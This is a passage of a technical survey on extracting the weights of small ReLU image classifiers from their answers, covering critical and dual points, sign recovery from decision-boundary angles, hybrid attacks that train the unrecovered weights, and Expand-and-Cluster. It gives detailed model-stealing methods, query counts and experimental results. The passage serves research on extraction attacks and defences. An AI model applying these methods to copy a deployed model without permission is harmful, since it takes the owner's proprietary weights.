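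| MNIST | 16 | First six | – | – | – |

In the third network, the attack found only 12 of the 16 signatures in layer 7, and too imprecisely to recover the signs. When the researchers supplied all the earlier layers without error, the same method recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in every layer of this network. The attack did much worse without this help because rounding errors accumulated. To limit these errors, Liu and colleagues rescale the equations so that no neuron's values are much larger than the others', and avoid critical points where the slope hardly changes, since those are hard to locate exactly.

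The share of weights recovered is a poor measure of a copy's quality. The attack found 99.9% of the relevant weights in the CIFAR-10 network, but about 98% of its weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. The missing 0.1% affected more than a quarter of inputs. On the other 74% or so, the copy's output was within 0.04% of the victim's.

More queries can recover some of the missing weights, because the attack just rarely reaches inputs where they have an effect. Others are *unreachable* by this method. A weight connects two neurons, and the attacker can measure it only at a critical point of the later neuron where the earlier one is on. If the earlier neuron is off at all of the later neuron's critical points, the attacker cannot measure the weight, even though both neurons may be on together elsewhere. In tests with the earlier layers supplied, doubling the number of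 critical points raised coverage from 71.4% to 79.5% for the wider MNIST network, which had no unreachable weights, but only from 74.1% to 74.8% for the narrower one, which had eight. Training could also fill such gaps.

### What the other logits add

Most of these attacks look at one output at a time. Abad and colleagues, who combine the jumps of all the logits into a more accurate signature, point out that these jumps also reveal outgoing weights. In the earlier example with a second logit, the two jumps were

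(6, −3, 0)

(2, −1, 0)

Each column is a multiple of the neuron's outgoing weights, (3, 1). In a deep network, an attacker who knows the earlier layers can still work out the signature from the rows. If the neuron is in the last hidden layer, the columns give the output layer's weights directly.

This suggests attacking a network from both ends, but Abad and colleagues explain why that does not work yet. The columns leave the output biases and the signs ambiguous, and the attacker cannot tell for certain whether a switch happened in the last hidden layer or an earlier one. Their experiments cover only networks with one hidden layer, but more accurate signatures should help in deep networks too, because rounding errors stopped Liu and colleagues at layer 7.

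### Finding neurons from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot find critical points by measuring slopes, because the label usually stays the same when a neuron switches. The attacker can see only the decision boundary, where the label changes. This boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a neuron's switching boundary. A point on such a bend is a *dual point*, since it lies on both boundaries (Ito and colleagues call it an intersection point).

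The network used earlier to explain direct recovery becomes a two-class classifier if it answers "yes" when O(x) is positive:

O(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1) + 0.5

The input (0, −1, 0.25) is a dual point of the first neuron, p. Both p's sum and O are zero there, and the second neuron is on. To find such a point, the attacker starts with two inputs that have different labels, searches between them for the decision boundary, and follows the boundary until it bends.

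The attacker then measures the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, its *normal*, on each side of the bend. On the side where p is on, after a step of 0.1 along x₁, the attacker can return to the boundary by adding 0.08 to x₂ or 0.2 to x₃. The normal is therefore proportional to (1, −0.1/0.08, −0.1/0.2), or (4, −5, −2). On the other side it is proportional to (1, 1, 1).

With logits, the attacker would subtract one gradient from the other and obtain (6, −3, 0), a multiple of p's weights. Labels reveal only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths. The weights must be some combination of the two normals, so they lie in the plane

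w₁ + 2w₂ − 3w₃ = 0

One dual point therefore leaves a whole plane of possible signatures. Suppose p has another dual point where a different neuron, with weights (0, 1, 1), is on, and the normals there are (0, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1). They give a second plane:

w₁ + 2w₂ − 2w₃ = 0

Together the equations give w₃ = 0 and w₁ = −2w₂, so the signature is (2, −1, 0). Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. Fixing the signature of a neuron with d inputs requires d − 1 independent equations, but one dual point and its surroundings supply at most d − 2, so at least two dual points are necessary. Deeper layers often require more because inactive neurons hide some of the weights.

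### Grouping the dual points

The first label-only attack on ReLU networks used the flat pieces of the decision boundary rather than these bends. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that the flat pieces contain enough information to recover all the weights of a two-class network. But the attacker does not know which neurons are on in each piece and has to try the possibilities. For n neurons in k hidden layers, the computing time is proportional to n·2^(n² + n + k). With one hidden layer, the exponent is 31 for 5 neurons and 111 for 10. The attack handled networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours, which is feasible only if nearly all the parameters are incoming weights of a handful of neurons.

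Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues introduced the attack based on dual points in 2025. They said it runs in polynomial time, which later work disputes. They tested it mainly on a CIFAR-10 network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and one of 64. Finding the dual points took about 16 hours and recovering the signs took 8.5 hours, but they used the victim's actual weights for both steps. These times also exclude sorting the points by neuron, which they estimated would take several weeks for a million points.

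Chen, Tang and colleagues made the sorting much faster. The 2025 method compares every pair of points by computing the rank (the number of independent rows) of a large matrix. The new test uses only the four normals of the two points. Their rank is at most 3 if the points belong to the same neuron, because the two planes then share a line, and normally 4 otherwise. The test needs at least four inputs, since four vectors in three dimensions are never independent.

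A second, even faster test estimates each signature from a single dual point. It takes one normal and subtracts its component along the other. In the example, this turns (4, −5, −2) into (5, −4, −1), which points in nearly the same direction as (2, −1, 0). The estimate improves in wide layers because random directions there are nearly perpendicular. Sorting 2,000 points from the CIFAR-10 network took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the 2025 method.

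When their attack used white-box gradients to find the dual points, it recovered all 256 signatures in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network and 238 of 256 in the second. Using only labels, it recovered the signatures of the first two layers of an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. It also recovered 26 signatures in the third layer, where the researchers limited the test to keep it practical. These experiments did not recover signs.

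### Signs from the angles of the decision boundary

To find a neuron's sign, the 2025 attack starts at a dual point, moves along the decision boundary in both directions, and measures the distance each way to the first bend caused by a neuron in a later layer. The distance should be shorter on the active side, because there the target neuron passes the change on. But earlier neurons also bend the boundary, and after each such bend the attacker has to remeasure the normal very accurately. According to Ito and colleagues, the method needs about 100 dual points per neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 in later ones. The original tests on trained networks all relied on access to the victim's weights.

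The inventors later added a demonstration that used only labels, on a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. They constructed the network's weights instead of training it. Its weight rows are perpendicular, and each neuron is on for about half of the inputs. Ito and colleagues show that this construction makes the signs unusually easy to find.

Ito and colleagues' own *cosine method* needs no further queries. On the off side of a bend, the normal combines the other active neurons' weights, and on the on side it also includes a multiple of the target neuron's weights. The on-side normal should therefore tend to align more closely with the target's signature, in the same or the opposite direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this alignment: it is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 or −1 when they are parallel.

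| Side of the bend | Normal | Cosine with (2, −1, 0) | Cosine squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| p on | (4, −5, −2) | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| p off | (1, 1, 1) | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The presumed active side is the one where the recovered sum is positive. The attacker subtracts the other side's squared cosine from this side's, which here gives 0.75 − 0.07 = 0.68. The result is positive, so the sign is right. If it were negative, the attacker would have to reverse the sign.

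The difference at a single dual point can be misleading, so the method averages it over many points. Ito and colleagues estimate how many points are needed for a layer of d neurons, half of them on. The off-side cosines have a variance of about 2/d and the on-side cosines about 6/d. Across dual points, the difference between the squared cosines has a mean of 4/d and a standard deviation of √80/d. With N points, the mean is √N × 4/√80 standard errors above zero, which reaches 3 at N = 45. Since d cancels out, about 50 points per neuron should be enough for any width.

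Plain cosines work poorly in deep or trained networks because the earlier layers stretch some directions more than others, and training makes many neurons point in similar directions. Ito and colleagues correct for the stretching by expressing the normals in the target layer's input space. To correct for the similarity between neurons, they use the signatures of the layer's other neurons to give less weight to directions that many of them share.

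They tested the corrected method on an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 dual points per neuron. It recovered 506 of 510 signs in layers 2 to 5. The 2025 method recovered 337 from the same points, but it needs far more than 50 per neuron. The researchers supplied error-free signatures and earlier layers, so the experiment tested only sign recovery.

A stricter check corrected the remaining four. The off-side normal must be an exact combination of the other active neurons' weights, and the on-side normal usually is not. In the example, (1, 1, 1) equals the second neuron's weights, so it must be the off-side normal. In the first layer of the MNIST network, the check works immediately because combinations of 127 neurons' weights cannot produce every direction in the 784-dimensional input space. In deeper layers, it becomes possible once the attacker knows most of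 the signs and can exclude the neurons that are off.

### The first trained deep networks extracted from labels

With this method, Ito and colleagues carried out the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone, in September 2026. As with logits, they had to reject signatures that belonged to deeper neurons. Labels add another kind of false signature, because in deep layers many dual points can lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary, and the attacker may then mistake the normal of that piece for a neuron's weights. The researchers discarded any group whose signature lined up with one of the measured normals at nearly every point, since a true signature does not do this. When none of a neuron's dual points revealed a weight, they recovered it from boundaries in the next layer.

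They attacked four networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer, and measured agreement on 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise.

| Victim's data | Hidden layers | Dual points | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100.000% |
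| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 400,000 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.744% |

The four missing neurons were dead or almost dead, meaning they were on for at most 1% of the noise inputs. Ito and colleagues suggest that such neurons and numerical errors may explain the remaining disagreements. But the network with the lowest agreement had no missing neurons, so numerical error is the more likely cause there. Its copy gave a different label for about 1,520 of the 100,000 inputs. Agreement on noise is easier to achieve if the victim gives most of the noise inputs the same label.

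### The sizes still out of reach

Ito and colleagues extracted networks with only about 14,000 parameters each, most of them in the first layer. Nearly all the queries went into collecting dual points, at about 265,000 queries per point. Most of those queries were used to measure the normals, which takes a separate search for every input value, so color photographs with 3,072 values would need several times as many queries as digits with 784.

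Deeper networks also require more points. Ito and colleagues collected 20 times as many for six hidden layers as for four. Chen, Tang and colleagues note that in deeper layers, recovering neurons that are almost always off typically takes millions of dual points. Even if each point took only as many queries as it does for digits, a million points would take 265 billion queries.

With access to logits, the largest deep network that Liu and colleagues extracted completely has about 25,000 weights. They name rounding errors as the main obstacle to going further. In narrow networks, neurons in deeper layers are also hard to tell apart from those in the target layer, while in wide networks the amount of computation is the greater problem. No attack described here has used only the victim's answers to extract a trained network that is both deep and hundreds of neurons wide.

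## Can training complete a deep network whose weights are only partly recovered?

Training can turn a partly recovered deep network into a working classifier, but so far the copies have matched their victims closely only on very easy tasks. Biswas and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 on networks with four hidden layers. The copies agreed with their victims on at least 99.3% of inputs when the victims were trained on simple artificial data, but on only 56 to 58% when the victims were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

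The 2020 hybrid attack started from a single hidden layer in which nearly every weight was right. In a deep network, the attacker may be missing whole layers and must also find the signs, the biases and the output layer. The extraction program in these experiments also read the victim's gradients, hidden activations and weights, which a real attacker would not have.

### What extraction supplied

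Six of the eight victim networks were trained to classify points from round Gaussian clusters, generated with scikit-learn's *make_blobs*. The other two were trained on CIFAR-10 and have the same layer sizes as the network attacked in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024). Biswas and colleagues extended that paper's code. Both CIFAR-10 networks classify about half of the images correctly, which is normal for fully connected networks on this task.

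For each design, one victim uses ReLU and the other uses Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The table shows how many signatures the program recovered.

| Victim | Neurons per hidden layer | Recovered with ReLU | Recovered with Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiniest | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 20 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Tinier | 16, 16, 16, 8 | 29 of 56 | 35 of 56 |
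| Tiny | 64, 64, 64, 64 | 139 of 256 | 226 of 256 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256, 256, 256, 64 | 499 of 832 | 807 of 832 |

The missing signatures are mostly in the deeper layers. In the CIFAR-10 network with ReLU, the program recovered 499 of the 512 signatures in the first two layers and none in the last two.

Neurons that are always off can cause such gaps, because no dual point reveals the weights on their outputs. The program requires a unique solution, so it rejects the whole signature. In a large sample of inputs, the three synthetic ReLU victims had 0, 1 and 2 third-layer neurons that never switched on. The program recovered 5 of 8, 0 of 8 and 0 of 64 signatures in their fourth layers, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

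A Leaky ReLU neuron still passes on 1% of its sum when the sum is negative, so it does not hide weights in this way. However, the Leaky ReLU counts were also helped by a looser test, which kept a candidate signature if it was close enough to the victim's true weights, a comparison an attacker could not make. Leaky ReLU also did not always give higher counts. Over eight repeated runs on the smallest victims, the program recovered an average of 4.9 of the 8 fourth-layer signatures with ReLU and 3.3 with Leaky ReLU.

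The comparison with the true weights was one of six ways in which the program used information that labels do not provide.

| What the program read | What it used the information for |
|---|---|
| Differences between logits | Detecting the decision boundary |
| Exact gradients of the logits | Locating the boundary more precisely |
| Hidden activations | Sorting dual points by neuron |
| True weights of the earlier layers | Recovering signatures in deeper layers |
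| True weights of the target neuron | Correcting the scale of a signature and checking it |
| True weights and biases | Making a first estimate of the signs |

Some of these shortcuts have replacements that use only labels, but the program can recover fewer signatures with them. Without the differences between logits, the program recovered 24 of the 256 signatures in the tiny ReLU victim, compared with 142 in a separate run that used them. For the Leaky ReLU version, the number fell from 231 to 88.

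Access to the true earlier layers also removes the errors that normally build up from layer to layer. Biswas and colleagues prove that the angle φ between a recovered signature and the true one satisfies

sin φ ≤ 2ε/δ

Here ε combines the measurement errors at the dual points with the errors in the earlier layers, and δ measures how firmly the equations determine the answer. The errors in the earlier layers are zero if the true layers are used. A real attacker would have to use recovered layers, and errors in those layers stopped Liu and colleagues at the seventh layer of one of their victim networks.

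### Filling in biases, outputs and signs

The attacker begins with the biases. At a dual point x*, the neuron's weighted sum plus bias is zero, so the recovered row Â gives the estimate

b̂ = −Â·ĥ(x*)

where ĥ(x*) is the output of the copy's previous layer. For the first neuron of the small network used earlier, the recovered row is (1, −0.5, 0) and one dual point is (0, −1, 0.25). The weighted sum there is 0.5, so the bias is −0.5.

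The program takes the median of up to 30 such estimates. If it has assigned one dual point to the wrong neuron and gets estimates of −0.5, −0.5 and 2, the median is still −0.5. But the median doesn't help if an error in the copy's earlier layers shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

The output layer has no ReLU, so the attacker cannot read its weights from switching boundaries. Instead, the attacker runs inputs through the copy's hidden layers and uses the results as features. *Multinomial logistic regression* then finds the output weights that best predict the victim's labels from those features. This problem is easy to solve because it has no poor local minima. However, many different output layers give the same labels, so a good fit does not mean the attacker has found the victim's output weights.

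Next, the attacker searches for better signs. To reverse a neuron's sign, the attacker multiplies its row and bias by −1, then checks whether the copy's predictions match the victim's stored labels more closely. Eight neurons have 256 sign combinations, so the attacker can try them all, but a layer of 64 has too many to try. A *greedy search* reverses one sign at a time and keeps the change if the match improves. It gets stuck when an improvement requires reversing several signs at once.

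*Simulated annealing* can escape by sometimes accepting a worse result. If a reversal changes the score from S to S′, the program accepts it with probability

min{1, e^((S′ − S)/T)}

The temperature T starts at 0.02 and falls to 0.0001. A reversal that lowers the score by 0.01 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the start and almost no chance at the end. *Parallel tempering* runs six searches at different temperatures and sometimes swaps their current solutions, so the colder searches can improve solutions found by the hotter ones, which explore more widely.

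The score S is usually the copy's average *margin*, which is its logit for the class the victim chose minus its highest logit for any other class. The margin can differ between two sets of signs that match equally many labels, and the attacker can compute it without seeing the victim's logits. The program still chooses the final signs by agreement.

The search is weak even under favorable conditions. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues reversed half of the signs in a victim with 256 hidden neurons. Greedy search raised the share of correct signs from 50% to 56%, simulated annealing with the margin raised it to 64%, and parallel tempering raised it to 67%, although the tests used slightly different sets of random seeds.

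More labels would not necessarily help. The paper proves that 6,830 labeled inputs are enough to choose the correct combination of eight signs with 95% confidence, if its agreement is at least five percentage points higher than every other combination's. If another combination predicts the same labels, no number of inputs can distinguish them. Refitting the output layer makes the signs even harder to identify, because the new output weights can compensate for some wrong signs. In 27 tests, the researchers tried all 256 sign combinations for a group of eight neurons. With the output layer fixed, the starting combination had the highest agreement, or tied for it, in 24 tests. When they refitted the output layer for each combination, it did so in only 3.

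In the last stage, the attacker holds the recovered rows fixed and trains the biases, the output layer and the unrecovered rows on the victim's labels. In most of the experiments, the program also alternated short periods of training with the sign search.

This training does not always improve the copy. In one run, it increased the disagreements on 1,000 inputs from five to eight. The program kept the best version it had checked during training, but it did not consider the untrained copy. After the researchers added that copy to the candidates, agreement could no longer fall on the inputs used to choose the version, though it could still fall on new inputs.

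### Masking gradients and restoring rows

The two ways to hold a row fixed give different results. *Gradient masking* sets the row's gradient to zero before each training step. *Row restoration* copies the saved row back after each step.

Masking alone does not keep the row constant because of *weight decay*, which shrinks weights slightly at every step to discourage large values. AdamW, the training algorithm used here, applies this shrinkage separately from the gradient. With a step size η and a decay setting λ, a masked row w changes to

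(1 − ηλ)w

The row keeps its direction but becomes shorter. For example, with η = 0.005 and λ = 0.0001, it would lose about 0.05% of its length over 1,000 steps.

The shrinkage matters because the bias does not shrink in the same proportion. The neuron with row (1, −0.5, 0) and bias −0.5 switches at x₁ = 0.5 when the other inputs are zero. If the row shrank by 10% while the bias stayed the same, the neuron would switch at x₁ = 0.556. Shrinking both by 10% would leave the boundary in place.

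AdamW also keeps a running average of past gradients, so a row that was trainable before masking may keep moving afterward. Restoring the row prevents both kinds of change, whatever the training algorithm does.

In the experiments, masking changed individual weights by at most about 0.00015, while restoration left the recovered rows exactly unchanged at all 672 checks in each of two test set-ups. The choice of method changed final agreement by at most 0.4 percentage points, so restoration is mainly useful to an attacker who wants to keep the exact recovered weights. Even with restoration, the boundaries can shift because the biases remain trainable.

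### How much do the recovered weights contribute?

Biswas and colleagues measured agreement after each stage for the synthetic victims. The table shows four of the six, with a distilled copy for comparison.

| Stage | Tiniest ReLU | Tiniest Leaky ReLU | Tinier ReLU | Tiny ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered rows only | 12.40% | 12.50% | 23.30% | 3.00% |
| Biases added | 22.80% | 2.80% | 0.00% | 14.34% |
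| Output layer fitted | 92.40% | 98.00% | 99.94% | 100.00% |
| Signs searched | 99.40% | 97.90% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Remaining weights trained | 99.70% | 98.90% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Distillation | 96.00% | 98.60% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from fitting the output layer. Before that, the output layer is random, so the scores in the first two rows are a poor measure of how good the hidden layers are. For the tiny ReLU victim, fitting the output layer raises agreement from 14.34% to 100%, so the sign search and training can't raise it further.

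A network can fit well with the wrong hidden weights as long as its features keep the classes apart, and random weights can often do that when the classes are well-separated clusters. The tiny ReLU victim provides evidence of this. The program recovered no signatures in its last hidden layer, either in the main run or in eight repeated runs, so the output layer received its features from 64 neurons whose rows the attacker had not recovered. These rows cannot all have been zero, since every input would then have produced the same features. They presumably still had their random starting values.

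The paper lacks an obvious control, which would replace all the recovered rows with random ones of the same length, then complete the network with the same labels and procedure. Without it, the synthetic results do not show that the recovered weights helped.

Other research makes this a serious concern. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with weights frozen at random values and only its hidden biases trained can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, if its hidden layer is wide enough. In the paper's experiments, such a network with 32,000 hidden neurons did about as well as a fully trained one on most of seven image tasks, including digits and clothing. The copies here are far narrower, but the attacker can also train their output layers and all the unrecovered rows.

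The missing control would also show whether the copies of the CIFAR-10 victims beat distillation because of the recovered rows or because of how the program fits and selects the rest of the network. The stage-by-stage results cannot show this because they cover only synthetic victims.

### The comparison with distillation

Biswas and colleagues compared their copies with surrogates trained only on labels. They measured agreement on data like the victim's and on *off-distribution* inputs, half of which were uniform random points within the range of the data and half Gaussian noise with three times the data's spread. Each cell below gives the hybrid copy's agreement, then the distilled copy's.

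| Victim | Ordinary inputs | Off-distribution inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tiniest ReLU | 99.30% / 96.10% | 21.66% / 33.04% |
| Tiniest Leaky ReLU | 100% / 98.60% | 58.80% / 37.56% |
| Tinier ReLU | 100% / 100% | 52.97% / 52.95% |
| Tinier Leaky ReLU | 100% / 100% | 61.23% / 51.32% |
| Tiny ReLU | 100% / 100% | 43.35% / 33.38% |
| Tiny Leaky ReLU | 100% / 100% | 28.35% / 37.41% |
| CIFAR-10 ReLU | 56.40% / 50.33% | 33.65% / 21.73% |
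| CIFAR-10 Leaky ReLU | 58.29% / 52.86% | 33.83% / 22.46% |

The hybrid method has no consistent advantage on the synthetic victims. On ordinary inputs, both methods reach 100% for four of the six victims, which is unsurprising because the victims are almost always right. On out-of-distribution inputs, distillation does clearly better than the hybrid method on two victims and clearly worse on three.

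On CIFAR-10, the hybrid copies lead on both kinds of input, and also on ordinary pictures that seem to lie far from a decision boundary. The ReLU copy matched the victim on 1,851 pictures where the distilled copy did not, while the reverse happened on 1,244. Chance variation among the 10,000 pictures is very unlikely to explain that gap. But the researchers trained only one copy per method, so the gap could vary between training runs.

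Even the better copies agree poorly with their victims. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two separately trained networks of the same design disagree on roughly as many test inputs as either gets wrong. The CIFAR-10 victims are wrong on about 48 to 49% of pictures, so by this rule a network trained independently on the correct labels would agree with them on about 51 to 52%. The distilled copies learned from the victims' own answers, yet their agreement is within two percentage points of what the rule predicts for their victims, one below and one above. The hybrid copies' agreement is about 5 to 7 points higher than the rule predicts.

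The rule is only approximate. At error rates of 50 to 60%, Jiang and colleagues found deviations of up to about 30% when the two networks were trained on the same data, which could account for the hybrid copies' lead. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, also warn that the rule can become less reliable as disagreement grows. A network trained without any queries might therefore match the CIFAR-10 victims about as well as the hybrid copies do.

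The distillation baseline may also be weaker than the best learning attacks. *CaBaGe* (2024), which generates its own inputs, reached 90.98% agreement with a different CIFAR-10 victim using only labels. The two figures are not directly comparable, but ideally a hybrid method should be tested against a learning attack that strong.

The program introduced another bias by using the evaluation pictures to decide when to stop training, so 56.40% and 58.29% are not results on untouched data. This probably explains only a small part of the lead. For 10,000 pictures, the standard error of the agreement is about half a percentage point, and the program compared at most about 50 versions of each copy, so picking the best would typically add no more than about one point. In a later experiment on the two smallest synthetic victims, the researchers reserved 5,000 inputs for the final test, and agreement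 still ranged from 98.90% to 99.92% over 40 runs.

The two methods did not have equal query budgets either. The researchers' statement that the distillation baseline had the same number of labels leaves out the queries used for extraction. In the repeated runs on synthetic victims, finding the dual points took between 0.7 million and 12 million label requests per run. The later stages needed labels for only 5,000 to 16,024 different inputs, although the program requested many of them repeatedly. The program also read gradients, activations and weights, which have no clear equivalent in label queries. *SoK* recommends comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same fidelity, but the paper does not make this comparison.

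In the repeated runs, the baseline also had privileged information because it started from the victim's biases and output layer, so those runs cannot show how the hybrid method compares with ordinary distillation.

### High agreement without the right weights

These experiments show that agreement and weight recovery are not the same thing. The table below averages the share of correct signs over the layers with recovered signatures.

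| Victim | Signatures recovered | Correct signs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinier ReLU | 29 of 56 | 35% | 100% |
| Tiny ReLU | 139 of 256 | 50% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 ReLU | 499 of 832 | 53% | 56.40% |
| CIFAR-10 Leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 54% | 58.29% |

The tiny ReLU copy matches its victim on every test input, even though the attacker recovered only 54% of the signatures and got about half of their signs wrong. The CIFAR-10 Leaky ReLU copy has 97% of the signatures but differs from its victim on more than 40% of the pictures.

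The 35% average for the smaller victim understates the share of signs that were right, because it gives every layer equal weight and the third layer had only one recovered signature. The rounded figure is possible only if that neuron's sign was wrong and 13 to 16 of all 29 signs were right. That is 45% to 55% overall, close to random guessing.

A wrong sign can change the predicted class even if every signature is exact. The small network from the previous section answers "yes" when O(x) is positive:

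O(x) = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1) + 0.5

At (0, 0, 0), the first neuron is off, the output is −1.5 and the answer is "no". If the attacker reverses that neuron's sign, its sum becomes 1 and the neuron switches on. The output rises to 1.5 and the answer becomes "yes", even though every signature in the copy is correct.

Reversing the sign of a ReLU neuron changes its output by |z|, where z is the neuron's sum before the ReLU. Biswas and colleagues prove that the label stays the same if the victim's highest logit exceeds the next by more than 2L|z|, where L is an upper bound on how much the later layers can amplify the change. This gap can be large when the data form well-separated clusters, so a copy may still give the victim's labels despite many sign errors. The gap is much smaller for photographs that the victim barely distinguishes. Refitting the output layer can compensate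 for some errors but does not restore the victim's hidden features.

Wrong signs are therefore a likely reason for the low agreement on CIFAR-10, along with errors in the biases and the output layer. Wrong signs can be avoided in a network of this size. Carlini and colleagues recovered all 832 signs in a network with the same layer sizes, although they too used the true earlier layers.

In another experiment, Biswas and colleagues made the first estimate of the signs without the victim's weights, using the copy's own hidden layers and an output layer fitted to labels instead. Over 24 runs on synthetic victims, the share of correct estimates fell from 69% to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The completed copies nevertheless agreed with their victims on an average of 99.7% of inputs. The 46% describes the estimates before the label-based search, which could still change them, so the finished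 copies may have had a different share of correct signs. The experiment also still used signatures obtained with privileged access.

A copy can match its victim on ordinary test data and still differ on off-distribution inputs. The tiny ReLU copy's agreement drops from 100% to 43.35% on such inputs. Ito and colleagues recovered nearly all of their victims' signatures and signs, and their copies reached at least 98% agreement on Gaussian noise. The victims and noise distributions differ, so the gap can't be attributed to correct weights alone. High agreement on noise also doesn't prove that the recovered weights are right, since a trained surrogate can match the victim there too. Researchers who attack their own test networks can compare the recovered weights directly with the victim's, after matching the neurons and allowing for changes of scale, but a real attacker doesn't have the victim's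 weights to compare.

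## What other ways are there to combine training with recovered weights?

The hybrid attacks described so far compute some weights from switching boundaries and train the rest. Attackers can also train first and extract the weights from the trained copies, compute only the output layer of a language model, or read weights from the device that runs the network. Training first recovers the weight directions of small networks to within a few degrees, and it also works for activation functions other than ReLU. In language models, attackers have recovered output layers cheaply, but a 2025 attempt to distill the remaining layers does not show that the recovered layer helped. Hardware can leak nearly every weight, but attackers then need access to the device itself, which is more than black-box access.

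### Training oversized copies first

A copy the same size as the victim often gets stuck during training, and a wider copy usually does better, as Xiao and colleagues found. But the wider copy has more neurons than the victim, so its weights do not match the victim's one for one. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) trains several wider copies and identifies which of their neurons correspond to the victim's.

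The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's width. The first step is to find a width at which a surrogate can match the victim's scores almost perfectly, which in most of the tests was four times the victim's width. The attacker then trains several surrogates of this width from different random starts and collects the incoming weights of all their first-layer neurons. A clustering program groups neurons whose weights are nearly the same. The attacker discards small clusters and clusters whose members point in different directions, then replaces each remaining cluster with one neuron from the best surrogate. Finally, the attacker trains the network to set the biases while holding the recovered weights fixed, then trains the whole network.

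A small example shows why a neuron that recurs across surrogates probably belongs to the victim. Suppose the victim has a single neuron and computes 3 ReLU(s), where s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. Two surrogates with four neurons each could both match it exactly:

A = ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(s) + 5 ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂) − 5 ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

B = 4 ReLU(s) − ReLU(s) + 2 ReLU(3x₂ − x₁) − 2 ReLU(3x₂ − x₁)

The victim's output has a crease along the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1, so an exact copy must have at least one neuron that switches there. A crease anywhere else would be an error, so the surplus neurons must cancel each other out. The victim's outputs do not determine where a canceling pair lies, so its position depends on the random start and differs between the two surrogates. The weights (2, −1) appear in both surrogates.

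The theorem behind this argument covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes a perfect match on unlimited data. Real surrogates never match perfectly, so the attacker needs several of them and must tolerate small differences. A neuron that recurs across surrogates could still be wrong, because they all learn from the same queries and could share an error if those queries leave something out.

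As in direct recovery, reversing a ReLU neuron's sign changes the output only by a linear function, so clustering cannot determine the sign. Expand-and-Cluster adds a linear function to the recovered layer and fits it by regression, which compensates for any reversed neurons without a search for the right signs. The recovered network therefore has a set of weights that the victim does not have.

### How accurate are the recovered neurons?

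Martinelli and colleagues first tested the method on small artificial victims they had designed to be hard to copy. One had four inputs and four hidden neurons. None of 20 surrogates of the same size reached zero error, but the method recovered the victim from surrogates at least twice as wide. With surrogates four times as wide as the victim, it recovered 118 of 150 artificial victims, 111 of them with exactly the right number of neurons.

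They then attacked image classifiers with one hidden layer. The table shows six of the 15 results. Sigmoid is an activation function that maps each sum to a value between 0 and 1, and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. The angles correspond to the average cosine distance between true and recovered weights.

| Victim's data | Activation | Victim's hidden neurons | Copy's size relative to victim | Angle between true and recovered weights | Typical logit error |
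|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Sigmoid | 256 | 1.08 | 1.6° | 0.0008 |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 1.7° | 0.0082 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 3.1° | 0.0037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sigmoid | 64 | 1.06 | 4.2° | 0.0012 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softplus | 64 | 1.06 | 9.6° | 0.0071 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 4.0° | 0.0023 |

According to the paper's abstract, the copies have less than 10% too many neurons, but five of the 15 exceeded that, and the ReLU copy for CIFAR-10 was nearly twice the victim's size. The copies' weights are also far less accurate than those from direct recovery, which had errors of about a billionth in the refined 2020 attack. The small logit errors suggest high fidelity, although the paper does not report how often the copies and victims predict the same class.

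However, the attack requires less of the oracle. The oracle must return scores, but the attacker can query it with ordinary pictures instead of points on random lines. The pictures don't have to come from the victim's task. When the researchers queried a digit classifier with pictures of clothing, the recovered weights were off by only about 1.2°, and the copy had 11% too many neurons.

Deeper layers are harder to recover because their neurons match the victim's only when the training error is too low to reach in practice. The attacker therefore recovers one layer, trains a new set of surrogates on its outputs, and repeats. This worked on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, using 50 surrogates. The copy had four surplus neurons in its last hidden layer, and its error was about a thousandth that of similar-sized networks trained from random starts. Martinelli and colleagues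 say that the computation needed to reach such low training errors limits the method to small networks.

### The output layer of a language model

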